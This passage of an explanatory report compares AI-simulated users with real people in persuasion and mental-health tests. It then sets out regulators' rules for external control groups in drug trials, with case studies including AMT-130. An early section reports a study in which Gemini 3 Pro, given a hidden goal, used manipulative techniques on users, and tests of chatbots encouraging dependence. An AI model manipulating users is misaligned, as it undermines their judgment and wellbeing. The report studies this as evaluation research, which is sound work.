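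The predictions for individuals were less accurate. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 mini's average was 0.01 points from the human average, but its prediction for a typical participant was off by 0.82 points. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest individual error, at 0.64. All six models predicted more frequent but smaller changes of view than occurred among the participants. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had essentially no correlation with the participants' own rankings.

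The results were much worse when the models had to guess the initial views from the rest of the persona. They produced too few people with strong opinions, and the final views were significantly biased for all six models. Removing demographic details and personality traits had no consistent effect. The symptom chatbot's makers would therefore do better to ask real patients before the conversation how worried they are than to write elaborate biographies, although Pohl and colleagues tested only opinions and a few short comments.

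In a conversation, a simulator would have to update its views repeatedly, and each error would carry over into the next update. The tendency to change too readily may also be worse with direct advice. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which language models moved towards the advice they received much more readily than people did, and rarely kept their first answer. In the reliance experiment, however, Mistral Small had the opposite bias, so an evaluator can't correct the results by assuming that simulated users are always too trusting or always too sceptical.

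Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with people who had argued about their own opinions. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, users post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The team took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had succeeded and one that hadn't, and asked eight models, playing the original poster, whether each reply had changed their view. GPT-5.5 did best, agreeing with the real posters 58.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore

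κ = (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178

The other models scored as low as 0.079, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models had no information about the posters beyond the original post, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between people that no simulator could have predicted. Some replies that the forum counts as failures may also have helped change someone's mind later in the discussion.

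Some of the errors were systematic. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 41.7% of the time but persuaded the models an average of 24.3% of the time. These replies made up just 1% of the sample, but if the pattern holds more generally, simulated users would be bad at revealing the harm done by emotional manipulation. The wording of the task also had a large effect. All eight models became harder to persuade when they had to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster. When playing the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted arguments that had failed with people, but as an observer it mostly rejected arguments that had worked.

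Simulated users can also change how often the tested model uses manipulative techniques on them. Akbulut and colleagues generated extra policy conversations with simulated users who varied in their expertise and resistance to advice. The table gives the share of Gemini 3 Pro's replies that contained a manipulative technique.

| Model's instructions | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
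| Hidden goal and manipulative techniques | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

Akbulut and colleagues describe the two sets of results as broadly similar. The simulation correctly showed that the instructions increased manipulation and identified the most common techniques. But both rates were more than twice as high as with people, so a developer could not use them to estimate how often real users would encounter manipulation. The study's results on changes in belief and behaviour all came from the human participants, whereas Anthropic's influence test used simulated targets.

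People can find a model persuasive without changing what they do, so evaluations need to observe behaviour as well as ask for ratings. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made similar donations whether they had advice from a model, advice from a person or no advice. A simulated user could match the participants' ratings and still wrongly suggest that the AI advice had affected their donations.

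### Mental-health conversations

Most checks on simulated users in mental health rely on experts to judge whether the conversation seems realistic. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, simulates users who differ in their level of risk and how open they are about it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians found the users mostly realistic overall and somewhat realistic in how they communicated. The risk level that clinicians perceived usually matched the one in the prompt, but the degree of openness matched exactly in only a minority of cases. This is a serious weakness because people who hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise.

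It is also unclear what clinicians should compare the conversations with. *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that clinicians may be most familiar with talk therapy, whereas people are usually much more direct with chatbots. Clinicians could therefore give a high realism rating to a simulated user who talks like a therapy patient but unlike the chatbot's actual users.

Other favourable results have similar limits. In *DiaCBT* (2025), three experts rated how well simulated therapy clients matched their written profiles and found them very accurate. This shows that the model could follow a detailed description, not that a real client with the same problems would say the same things. *PatientAct* (2026) had both people and GPT-5.4 rate how natural simulated clients were, including how quickly they opened up and how they resisted the therapist. On some of these qualities, the human raters agreed only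 moderately with each other, and their ratings correlated only weakly with GPT-5.4's (0.09 to 0.29). A developer who used GPT-5.4's ratings to improve simulated clients might make them less realistic.

Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) compared simulated clients with people in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*. Student counsellors held 64 text conversations with other students playing clients and 74 with clients played by Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, using the same case studies. A classifier sorted every sentence by its purpose. Clients played by students used 59.1% of their sentences to explain and clarify their problems, compared with 45.5% for simulated clients, which disclosed everything sooner and moved on to solutions.

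The counsellors also behaved differently, using 23.2% of their sentences to guide and structure the conversation with human clients but only 12.2% with simulated ones. Some of this gap may be due to the platform and the students, which differed between the two sets of conversations. The human clients were also students playing a part, not people in distress. But if an easy client changes what a human counsellor does, it could also change what a chatbot does, and a test might then miss how the chatbot handles someone who struggles to explain what is wrong.

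Dependence is even harder to simulate. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used Petri to test nine chatbots with simulated users with various vulnerabilities, including a tendency to seek closeness with the chatbot and rely on it exclusively. The framework's developers say that these users are meant to stress the chatbots and are not calibrated to real patients. Such a test can show whether a chatbot encourages a user who already wants to depend on it, but not how many people would become dependent, because the evaluator wrote the dependence into the persona. Someone who turns to a chatbot every night may gradually stop calling friends, and a researcher would have to follow real users for weeks or months to find out how often that happens.

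## What drug regulators require of an external control

Bean and colleagues could tell that their simulated patients were misleading because they had also run the trial with people. A drug regulator reviewing an external control usually can't make that comparison, since a company with a full randomised control group would not need outside records. Regulators therefore ask how the company chose and measured its comparison group, and whether bias alone could have produced the result.

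American law allows external controls. To approve a drug, the FDA generally needs evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations, and the regulation that describes them, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (21 CFR 314.126, 2010), recognises historical controls as one of several kinds of control. Companies can also consult the ICH guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, which the FDA published in 2001. The FDA's draft guidance of February 2023 covers external controls in much more detail. Most of it is advice, and a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

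The draft warns that in many situations an external control is unlikely to show credibly that a drug works, and that companies should then choose another design, no matter how rare the disease is.

### Choosing the control before seeing the results

The FDA wants a company to finish its protocol before the trial begins. The protocol should specify the source of the external patients, the rules for including them, the outcomes and the method of analysis. The company should also submit its statistical plan before it enrols anyone.

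A company that chooses its control group after seeing the results can choose one that makes its drug look better than it is, even without meaning to. Suppose half of all patients survive for a year whether or not they take the drug, and five registries each hold records on 100 similar patients. Survival will differ between the registries by chance, and the lowest of the five rates will be about 44% on average. If the company picks that registry as its control, the drug will appear to raise survival by about six percentage points on average.

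Under a draft guideline from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2025), a company that finds its control group after the trial has to show that it didn't pick a dataset with unusually poor results when a better one existed for the same population. The MHRA also warns that adding an external control to a trial the company has already analysed without one can increase the risk of a type I error (finding an effect that isn't there). If each of the two analyses has a 5% chance of this error, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 10%.

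To prevent such choices, the FDA asks companies to design the study without seeing how the external patients fared. Companies may still check whether a registry contains the variables they need and how many values are missing. Japan's regulator, the PMDA, similarly tells companies in *Points to consider for externally controlled trials* (2025) to document these checks and avoid looking closely at outcomes while making them. Designing the study without knowing the outcomes is harder when the control group comes from a trial whose results are already public. The company must explain why it chose that trial, and the FDA is especially wary if the trial's control patients fared differently from what earlier experience would suggest.

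The FDA also wants a record of every data source the company examined, including those it rejected, with the reasons for each decision. It recommends using datasets that automatically log who opened them and which analyses each person ran. Without such a record, a reviewer who receives data from one registry can't tell whether the company tried others first.

Planning everything in advance may be impossible. Several speakers at a November 2025 EMA workshop said that researchers often don't know how an outside database is organised until they start working with it (EMA, 2025). Participants suggested fixing the rules for making decisions instead of a full list of variables, and having an independent committee review the data. The PMDA takes a similar approach to the common problem that the planned method may fail to make the two groups similar enough. It says the company should state beforehand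 what would count as failure and what it would do next.

### Comparable patients

An external control is most useful when doctors know how the disease develops without treatment. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, for example, so cancer researchers often test a new drug without a control group and count how many patients' tumours shrink. The FDA considers external controls unsuitable when the course of a disease is poorly understood or varies a great deal.

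Even a predictable disease can seem to change when doctors start diagnosing it differently. Suppose someone with a genetic disorder develops symptoms at 40 and dies at 50. A doctor who diagnosed the disorder when symptoms appeared would record ten years of survival, but if a genetic test had found it at 30, the record would show twenty. A trial that recruited patients through genetic testing and compared them with older records of patients diagnosed from symptoms would make a useless drug appear to extend life.

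The company should apply the trial's entry rules to the external patients as well. Before choosing the design, it should confirm that the outside records contain the main facts that predict outcomes, such as smoking history and how well patients manage everyday activities. It can then match or weight the external patients to resemble the trial's participants. Many researchers use a propensity score for this:

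propensity score = Pr(person is in the treated group | recorded characteristics)

Comparing people with similar scores tends to balance the characteristics used to calculate the score. The PMDA wants companies to choose those characteristics in advance, because an analyst who already knows the external patients' outcomes could adjust the score until the drug looked good.

The company then has to check whether the balancing worked. One measure that the FDA mentions is the standardised mean difference:

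standardised mean difference = (average in trial − average in external group) / standard deviation

If the average age is 60 among the trial's participants and 64 among the external patients, and the standard deviation is 10 years, the standardized difference is −0.4. The company should decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept. The FDA doesn't prescribe a limit or a method of analysis, but it cautions that more complicated methods usually rest on more assumptions, many of which nobody can verify.

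These methods can balance the groups only on factors that someone recorded. As the MHRA notes, nobody can know whether the analysis includes every important factor, so the results have to be very convincing, especially if a randomised trial was possible. The MHRA suggests repeating the comparison with two or more external groups. Similar results are reassuring if the groups have different weaknesses. But if none of the sources recorded how frail the patients were, every comparison could give the same wrong answer.

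External patients should also come from the same period and region as the trial participants where possible. Treatments, supportive care and diagnostic tests change over time, and the FDA says statistics alone can't easily correct for this. Regions and health systems differ in insurance coverage and access to intensive care, among other things. Routine records may not include every other treatment a patient received, or the exact dose. The MHRA and the PMDA prefer external patients who were treated while the trial was running, although the PMDA warns that these patients may still differ from the participants because they didn't join the trial.

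### Comparable outcomes

The same outcome has to be measured in both groups, in the same way and at similar times. Cancer trials often measure how long patients live before their tumours grow, using scans at fixed intervals. Suppose a tumour starts growing in the third month. A trial that scans patients every two months will find the growth at month four, but a hospital that scans every six months will find it at month six, so its patient will seem to have gone two months longer without growth. This mismatch makes the drug look worse than it is, but other mismatches can make it look better.

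According to the FDA, routine records are more reliable for events that are objective or need immediate attention, such as strokes and heart attacks. They are less reliable for milestones such as a child's ability to sit or walk, which doctors usually record less rigorously than researchers do.

In most externally controlled trials, patients and their doctors know who is receiving the new drug, and their hopes may influence how they judge its effects. The FDA therefore wants outcomes to be assessed, whenever possible, by people who don't know which group a patient belongs to. An independent panel might have to reread old scans from the external group. Such blinding won't work for outcomes patients report themselves, which is one reason the MHRA prefers objective outcomes.

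The company also needs a plan for missing data. Suppose 60 of 100 external patients survive for a year and 40 die, but 20 of the 40 had changed doctors, so their deaths are missing from the records. Leaving those 20 patients out gives a survival rate of 75% (60 / 80) instead of 60%. Analysts can instead estimate the missing outcomes, but they have to make assumptions about why the data is missing, and they often can't check those assumptions. The FDA wants companies to find out before the trial, where they can, how much data is missing, and to test later how much the result depends on their assumptions.

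Finally, the company must give the FDA data on each patient in both groups. This is a legal requirement, unlike most of the draft's recommendations. If someone else owns the external data, the company's contract with the owner should give the FDA access to the data and to the original records for inspections. Summaries are a poor substitute because they don't show how patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes. A published average age, for example, doesn't show whether the older patients were the ones who died. IQWiG (2025), the German institute that assesses the benefits of new drugs, says that researchers can adjust reliably for differences between groups only if they have individual patients' data. It adds that the submissions it receives often fail to meet basic requirements for comparisons with external controls.

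### Time zero and immortal time

Time zero, or the index date, is when researchers start counting a patient's follow-up. In a randomised trial, it is usually when the patient qualifies and researchers assign the treatment. Outside records contain no such assignment, so researchers have to choose time zero themselves, and a poor choice can make a useless drug look effective even if the treated and control patients are identical.

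The FDA gives the example of patients whose previous treatment has failed. Suppose the company counts survival from the date of that failure, patients need two months of tests before they can start the new drug, and the drug has no effect. The company looks at 100 patients who are due to receive the drug and 100 similar patients in a registry who receive no further treatment.

| | Due to receive the drug | Registry |
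|---|---|---|
| Previous treatment failed | 100 | 100 |
| Died in the first two months | 20 | 20 |
| Died later in the first year | 30 | 30 |
| Alive after one year | 50 | 50 |
| Included in the analysis | 80 | 100 |
| Apparent one-year survival | 62.5% | 50% |

The two groups had identical outcomes. But the company's analysis includes only people who took the drug, so it leaves out the 20 who died while waiting for it. The registry group has no such exclusion, so its 20 early deaths count. The drug therefore appears to raise survival by 12.5 percentage points. Epidemiologists call the two-month wait "immortal time", because everyone counted in the treated group must have survived it. Adding patients wouldn't shrink this gap, because it comes from bias rather than chance.

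The company could correct this by including the 20 people who died before starting the drug, which gives a survival rate of 50 / 100 in both groups. Or it could start counting at two months and leave out everyone who had died by then, which gives 50 / 80 in both. The second rate applies only to patients who live long enough to start treatment.

Real records are messier than this example, because waiting times vary and an untreated patient has no starting date. The MHRA recommends setting that date at the point when the external patient could feasibly have begun the new treatment. At the EMA's workshop, Laurent Azoulay of McGill University said the right moment is when randomisation would have occurred if the study had been a randomised trial.

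A sudden event such as a heart attack often provides a clear date for both groups. The FDA says it may be impossible to find a clear date when a condition worsens gradually. In other cases there are too many possible dates, as when a patient meets the entry rules after each of several treatments fails. That patient is likely to be sicker, with less time left to live, after the third failure than after the first.

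### Why the expected effect should be large

Meeting all these criteria reduces bias, but nobody can be sure that it removes it. The difference that a company observes is made up of three things:

observed difference = true effect + bias + chance error

A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but not bias. Suppose reviewers think bias could account for up to ten percentage points. If survival is 40 points higher with the drug, and the study is large enough to ignore chance, at least 30 of those points must be a real effect. If survival is only eight points higher, bias could explain the whole difference.

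The FDA says in its draft guidance that external controls are more likely to be convincing when the company expects a large effect on a well-understood outcome. If the company expects a modest effect, an external control may not be appropriate. This rule is older than the draft, and the FDA cites the ICH guideline and the federal regulation in support of it. The PMDA also wants existing evidence about the drug to suggest an effect large enough to stand out from the possible bias.

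A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if it were due to chance alone. Without randomisation, a difference can have causes other than chance and the drug. Burger (2025) writes in *A practical framework for external control trials* that the p-value is then no longer directly associated with the difference between treatments. The MHRA says that a statistically significant result may not be enough to show that the drug has any effect.

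IQWiG suggests changing the test. Usually, researchers ask whether they can rule out an effect of zero. With a "shifted" null hypothesis, they ask whether they can rule out an effect as small as δ, the amount that bias might plausibly explain:

test statistic = (estimated effect − δ) / standard error

By the usual standard, the drug passes if the result is above about 1.96. Suppose the estimated effect is 15 points and the standard error is 5. The ordinary test, with δ = 0, gives 3, so the drug clearly passes. With δ = 10, the result is 1 and the drug fails. If the estimated effect were 40 points, the result with δ = 10 would be 6 and the drug would pass easily.

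This makes the large-effect rule precise, but someone still has to choose δ, and the trial's own data can't show how large the unmeasured bias is. Participants in the EMA's workshop said researchers still don't know how to quantify the extra uncertainty from external data. A badly chosen time zero or a much sicker control group can also produce a large difference when the treatment has little effect, so a company has to meet the other criteria however large the difference is.

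The rule is hard on a company whose drug helps modestly with a rare disease, since it may struggle to recruit enough patients for a randomised trial. RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*, a report from a society for regulatory professionals, says that a few commenters on the FDA's approach to rare-disease studies asked the agency to reconsider its focus on randomised trials. The MHRA seems somewhat more flexible. It says it is more likely to accept an external control if the expected effect is large, or if a randomised trial would be unethical, impractical or very slow, and it doesn't rule out external controls in any general situation. But its example of a suitable study has both a rare disease and a large expected effect. A small effect would still be hard to distinguish from bias, whatever the reason for not randomising.

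### Why external controls can't show that a treatment is no worse

Some trials aim to show only that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, perhaps because it is cheaper or easier to take. In these non-inferiority trials, the company has to show that

new treatment's success rate − existing treatment's success rate > −margin

where the margin is the largest loss that doctors would accept. The FDA does not recommend external controls for this purpose. Its draft says so in a footnote without explaining why, but a simple example shows the danger.

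Suppose the existing treatment works for 70% of patients and the new one for 60%, and the margin is seven points. The new treatment should fail. But if the external patients were sicker than those in the trial, the existing treatment may have worked for only 60% of them. The two treatments would then look equally good, and the new one would pass. Bias can mislead reviewers more easily here than when a company claims a large benefit, because it only has to hide a small difference rather than create a large one.

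Careless measurement also helps the company in a non-inferiority trial. Suppose both groups' records are wrong for one patient in five, with successes entered as failures and failures as successes. The success rates of 70% and 60% then become 62% and 56%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, and the new treatment passes if the sample is large enough. In a trial that aims to show a benefit, the same errors would shrink the measured benefit and make the trial more likely to fail, so the company has a reason to measure carefully. AI developers make a non-inferiority claim when they say that a new chatbot is no more harmful than the previous one.

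### Where the rules stand

The FDA's text still seems to be a draft almost four years after it came out. The agency's website listed it as one in March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Other regulators have also published mostly preliminary documents.

| Regulator | Main document | Status in early December 2026 | Covers adding outside data to randomised controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
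| FDA | Draft guidance, February 2023 | Apparently still a draft | No |
| PMDA | "Early Consideration", March 2025 | Published as a provisional view | No |
| MHRA | Draft guideline, May 2025 | Apparently still a draft | Yes |
| EMA | Concept paper, May 2026 | Fuller paper not yet published, as far as is known | No |

In Europe, the EMA's concept paper says that specific guidance on external controls is "currently lacking". A planned reflection paper will set out minimum requirements and discuss how comparisons planned in advance differ from those a company makes when some results are already known. The EMA intended to discuss a draft in the last quarter of 2026, hold a three-month public consultation and adopt the paper by mid-2027. In August 2026, the EMA's website still said the paper was yet to be drafted.

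The November 2025 workshop gives some idea of what the paper may contain, although the EMA stresses that its summary is neither an official position nor a consensus. Participants thought that external controls could support decisions when randomisation isn't feasible, but could not replace randomised trials. Miguel Hernán recommended target trial emulation, in which researchers first describe the randomised trial they would ideally run and then copy its features as closely as the data allow. In an externally controlled trial, the company gives patients the new drug under a protocol, so researchers need to emulate only the control arm.

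Ruthanna Davi of Medidata, which sells external controls, gave the most optimistic talk. She presented three cancer studies in which careful data preparation and propensity scores made the results from external controls agree with those from randomised ones. Participants asked whether methods that work for well-studied diseases would also work where randomised trials are difficult or impossible. Studies like these can't answer that, because they need a randomised control group for comparison. Researchers who validate simulated participants in one setting and use them in another have the same problem. Participants also noted that the best comparison data often come from the control groups of earlier trials and are hard for other researchers to obtain, while widely available records are often not good enough.

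The MHRA closed its consultation in July 2025 and had not published a final guideline by June 2026. Its draft compares the possible designs more fully than the others do. The MHRA prefers adding outside data to a small randomised control group over using an external control alone, because reviewers can then check whether the outside patients had similar outcomes to the randomised ones. If the outcomes are very different, the company will find it hard to justify combining the two sets of data.

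Japan's document is already in use, but it is an Early Consideration, which gives the PMDA's thinking while evidence is still accumulating. Tanaka and Ando (2025) explain in *Early Considerationの概要*, a briefing for companies, that this thinking may change. The PMDA limits external controls to cases where a randomised trial is difficult, the disease takes a predictable course, and enough is known about what influences that course.

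None of these documents sets requirements for a control group of generated patients. The FDA's draft mainly covers records of individual patients from trials or ordinary care, and the PMDA assumes that companies have such records. The MHRA expressly excludes "synthetic or virtual control arms comprising simulated patient data", as well as trials that use computer simulations instead of patients. The EMA has yet to define synthetic data and digital twins, and hasn't said whether it would accept either as a control.

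## Where external controls have failed

Comparisons with external controls have gone wrong in four ways. Some failed a criterion, and for others nobody could check whether they met it. Some met the criteria but still did not show whether the treatment worked. In others, the regulator applied the same criteria differently from one meeting to the next. AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, has run into most of these problems since 2024, and the FDA has yet to decide whether to approve it.

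### How often outside comparisons agree with randomised trials

Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith ran an early test of historical controls in *Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (1982). They found six treatments, including anticoagulants after a heart attack and coronary artery surgery, that researchers had studied both with historical controls and in randomised trials. The treatment was found better than the alternative in 44 of the 56 studies with historical controls (79%), but in only 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%).

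Differences between the control groups accounted for most of this disagreement. Historical control patients generally did worse than randomised ones, which made the treatments look better. Adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics, where possible, barely changed the results. Some of the randomised trials were too small to detect a real benefit, so the 20% may understate how well the treatments worked. But small samples can't explain why the historical controls did consistently worse than the randomised ones.

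Researchers can do much better with modern databases and methods. In RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project, Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues used American insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised drug trials. For each trial, they looked for patients who would have qualified, and compared those who started one drug with similar patients who started the other treatment. They published the results in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023).

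| | All 32 trials | 16 trials they could imitate closely | The other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between database and trial results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreed on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

If two randomised trials of the same size estimate the same effect, the second estimate falls inside the first trial's confidence interval only about 83% of the time, because both estimates contain chance error. The 88% for closely imitated trials is therefore about as good as anyone could expect, but the 50% for the others is poor.

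Wang and colleagues divided the trials into these two groups after seeing the results, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The project was also easier than most externally controlled trials because both groups of patients came from the same database, which recorded their outcomes in the same way.

### Control groups that weren't comparable

In the 1990s, many cancer doctors believed that very high doses of chemotherapy could save women with high-risk breast cancer. The doses destroyed the bone marrow, so doctors collected some of each patient's marrow or stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. William Peters and colleagues (1993) gave this treatment to 85 women whose cancer had reached at least ten lymph nodes. After two and a half years, an estimated 72% were alive without a relapse, compared with 38% to 52% of similar women in three earlier trials.

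Peters and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 785 women and reported it in 2005. After five years, 61% of the high-dose group and 58% of the lower-dose group were alive without a relapse, a difference that chance could easily explain. Overall survival was 71% in both groups. The high-dose treatment killed 33 women, and the lower dose killed none.

The earlier advantage of at least 20 percentage points came mostly from the choice of comparison group. In the randomised trial, the lower-dose group did better after five years than the women in the older trials had done after two and a half. The lower-dose group may have benefited from extra chemotherapy, since even the lower dose was added to standard treatment. But women in the randomised trial also had to be fit enough for a transplant, and thorough scans probably excluded some whose cancer had already spread unnoticed. The older trials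 would have included such women. An expected large effect is therefore a poor safeguard against a misleading comparison if the two groups were selected differently.

Biohaven developed a more recent drug, troriluzole, for spinocerebellar ataxia, a group of inherited diseases that gradually destroy a person's coordination. In a randomised trial, patients who took it did not do significantly better after 48 weeks than those on placebo. Biohaven then compared patients who took the drug for up to three years with an external control group of untreated patients from natural history studies, which record how a disease develops without the new treatment. In 2024 it reported that the drug slowed the disease by 50% to 70%.

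The FDA refused to approve troriluzole in November 2025. According to Biohaven, the agency's reasons included potential bias, design flaws, unmeasured confounding and a failure to fix the analysis in advance (pre-specification). Biohaven had said that it designed the external comparison in discussion with the FDA, but it did so after it knew the results of the randomised trial, which pre-specification is meant to prevent. The objection about unmeasured confounding applies to any external comparison.

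Rejecting the comparison may also harm patients. Fierce Biotech's *Pressure builds as back-and-forth between uniQure and FDA intensifies* reports testimony to Congress from Jeremy Schmahmann, a neurologist at Harvard. He said the FDA had proposed either another placebo-controlled trial, lasting five to eight years, or randomly withdrawing the drug from patients who were benefiting. He said patients on placebo would die and called this unethical. His argument is strong if troriluzole works, but the FDA thought Biohaven had failed to establish that it does.

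### AMT-130 and the patients who left the database

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that gradually impairs movement, thinking and the ability to live independently. uniQure designed the treatment AMT-130 to reduce production of the protein that damages brain cells, and surgeons deliver it into the brain in a single operation. The main outcome is the cUHDRS, a score that combines measures of movement, thinking and everyday function and falls as the disease worsens. The external control comes from Enroll-HD, a long-running study of people with the disease.

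In the first three-year results, from September 2025, high-dose patients had lost an average of 0.38 points and matched controls 1.52, according to touchNEUROLOGY. A year later, uniQure (2026) published further results using updated Enroll-HD data.

| Analysis | High-dose patients | Their average change | Controls' average change | Slowing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months, 2025 | 12 | −0.38 | −1.52 | 75% | 0.003 |
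| 36 months, updated control | 15 | −0.28 | −1.39 | 80% | 0.005 |
| 48 months, updated control | 12 | −0.90 | −1.61 | 44% | 0.144 |
| 48 months, earlier control | 12 | not given | not given | 53.5% | 0.041 |

The slowing is the share of the controls' decline that the treated patients avoided:

slowing = 1 − (treated patients' decline / controls' decline)

At 48 months, the 12 treated patients had lost an average of 0.90 points, compared with 1.61 for the updated control, so the slowing was 1 − (0.90 / 1.61), or 44%. This result was not statistically significant. When uniQure compared the same patients with the earlier version of the control, the slowing was 53.5% and statistically significant (p < 0.05). If the treated patients' average was still −0.90, the earlier controls must have lost about 1.94 points (0.90 / 0.465).

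The two p-values make the results look more different than they are. A difference of 0.71 points with a p-value of 0.144 implies a standard error of about 0.49 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 1.7 points. The same calculation with the earlier control gives an interval from just above zero to about 2.0 points. With either control, the data from the 12 treated patients are compatible with no benefit or a large one.

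uniQure also hadn't planned the comparison with the earlier control before seeing the results, and it labelled the analysis post hoc. The choice wasn't arbitrary, since the earlier control was an earlier version of the same database. But if uniQure offered the 53.5% as its main evidence, it would break the rule that companies choose their control in advance.

uniQure's explanation for the weaker result is that too many controls had left the study. By 48 months, 53% of the matched controls' data was missing. The company found that patients who stopped taking part had been getting worse faster than those who stayed. If so, the remaining controls were unusually healthy, their average decline was too small, and the therapy looked less effective than it was.

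The controls' own results offer some support for this. They lost 1.39 points in the first three years, or about 0.46 a year, but apparently only 0.22 in the fourth. Victor Sung, a neurologist quoted in uniQure's announcement, says the disease typically speeds up, and he also attributes the apparent slowdown to patients leaving.

Nobody knows how the missing patients fared after they left, but it is possible to calculate how badly they would have to have done. Suppose the −1.61 is a simple average for the 47% who remained. If the missing patients lost m points on average, the decline for all the controls would be

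0.47 × 1.61 + 0.53 × m

A slowing of 53.5% would require m to be about 2.2 points, around 40% more than the patients who stayed had lost, which seems quite possible. Restoring the original 75% would require m to be about 5.4 points, more than three times what those patients had lost. These figures are only a rough guide, because uniQure's statistical model may already have dealt with some of the missing data, but they suggest that missing controls can't account for the whole change between the third year and the fourth.

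The treated patients' results also got worse. The first three-year analysis had 12 high-dose patients, presumably the same 12 as at 48 months. They lost 0.38 points in three years and about 0.52 in the fourth. The estimated slowing therefore fell from 75% to 53.5% even with the earlier control, and the updated control reduced it by only another 9.5 percentage points.

uniQure also points to the patients who had the low dose. By 48 months they had lost 1.94 points, compared with 0.91 for the high-dose group in that analysis. Both groups had brain surgery and received the therapy, so neither a placebo effect nor missing controls can easily explain the difference. But there were only 12 patients at each dose. The studies increased the dose as they went along, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The low-dose patients even lost more than the high-dose group's external controls on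 the cUHDRS, yet on a separate measure of everyday function they lost less (0.70 points against 0.94). With groups this small, such inconsistencies may be chance.

uniQure had partly chosen Enroll-HD to avoid missing data. uniQure (2025) listed lower dropout among the database's advantages over older studies, along with longer follow-up and many more patients. These were sensible reasons. The database was still unable to provide a reasonably complete comparison for the fourth year, and a company can't ask someone else's patients to come back.

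### A planned analysis that left the question open

The three-year analysis followed the rules much more closely. uniQure had discussed the outcome, the database and the time point with the FDA months before it announced the result. It fixed its statistical plan beforehand and selected controls who resembled the treated patients. But in June 2025, uniQure planned to weight the controls in the main analysis and use matching only as a check, while the headline result in September came from matched controls. It was about to send the FDA a revised plan in June, so it may well have made the change before seeing any three-year results.

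None of this could show how much patients' expectations contributed to the results. People who have had brain surgery to treat a fatal disease may feel better, try harder in tests or describe their daily lives more hopefully. The Enroll-HD controls had no such reason for hope. Pharmaceutical Executive's *uniQure and FDA Clash Over Regulatory Decision for Huntington's Disease Therapy* (2026) reports that the FDA raised this objection but didn't dispute the 75% figure.

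uniQure had some randomised evidence on the question. In its American study, 16 patients received AMT-130 and ten had sham surgery, which imitates the operation without delivering the therapy. For the first 12 months, the study was blinded. The FDA said there was no treatment effect at the end of that period, although the comparison with outside patients did show a benefit at one year. A senior official asked why the two comparisons disagreed.

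If the treated patients did better than the external controls but no better than the sham group, the sham group must also have done better than the external controls. Patients' expectation of improvement could explain that, as could other differences between people who volunteer for brain surgery and people who join an observational study, including the care they receive. With ten sham patients, it could also be chance.

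HDBuzz's *The road ahead for uniQure*, an article on a news site run by Huntington's researchers, points out that the sham comparison was very small and that uniQure had designed that part of the study to test safety. Untreated patients lose about 0.46 points a year, so a therapy that stopped the disease completely would produce a difference of about that size at 12 months. If individual changes over a year have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error with ten high-dose and ten sham patients is √(2/10), or 0.45 points. By this rough calculation, the study would find that difference statistically significant less than one time in five. The sham result is therefore weak evidence that AMT-130 doesn't work, but it is a good reason to doubt that the external controls were a fair comparison.

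The three-year result has little margin for bias. The high-dose group did 1.12 points better than the updated control, with a standard error of about 0.40. This result would fail IQWiG's shifted test, which checks whether an effect is larger than the likely bias, if the bias could be more than about 0.34 points. At 48 months, replacing one version of Enroll-HD with another seems to have moved the controls' average by 0.33 points, before any allowance for expectations.

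uniQure has another measure that hope shouldn't affect. Damaged nerve cells release a protein called neurofilament light, and its level in the high-dose patients' spinal fluid was 6% below the starting level at three years and 4% above it at four. Untreated patients' levels over the same period would make those figures easier to interpret. The FDA had agreed, by uniQure's account, to treat reductions in this protein only as supporting evidence.

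The two sides also disagree about whether Huntington's is a suitable disease for an external control. Sung emphasises that it always gets worse and doesn't slow down by itself. The FDA official emphasised that it varies between patients and that effects on it are hard to detect. Both can be right, because doctors can confidently predict that a patient will decline but not how fast. uniQure claims to have slowed the decline, but an external control would be far more convincing for a therapy that made patients recover.

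### The FDA's changing position

The FDA's position on this evidence has changed twice. According to uniQure (2024), the agency agreed in late November 2024 that the existing trials and a natural history control "may serve as the primary basis" for an application for accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on earlier evidence while the company runs a trial to confirm the benefit. In June 2025 the company reported further agreement, including that Enroll-HD might be an acceptable source of controls.

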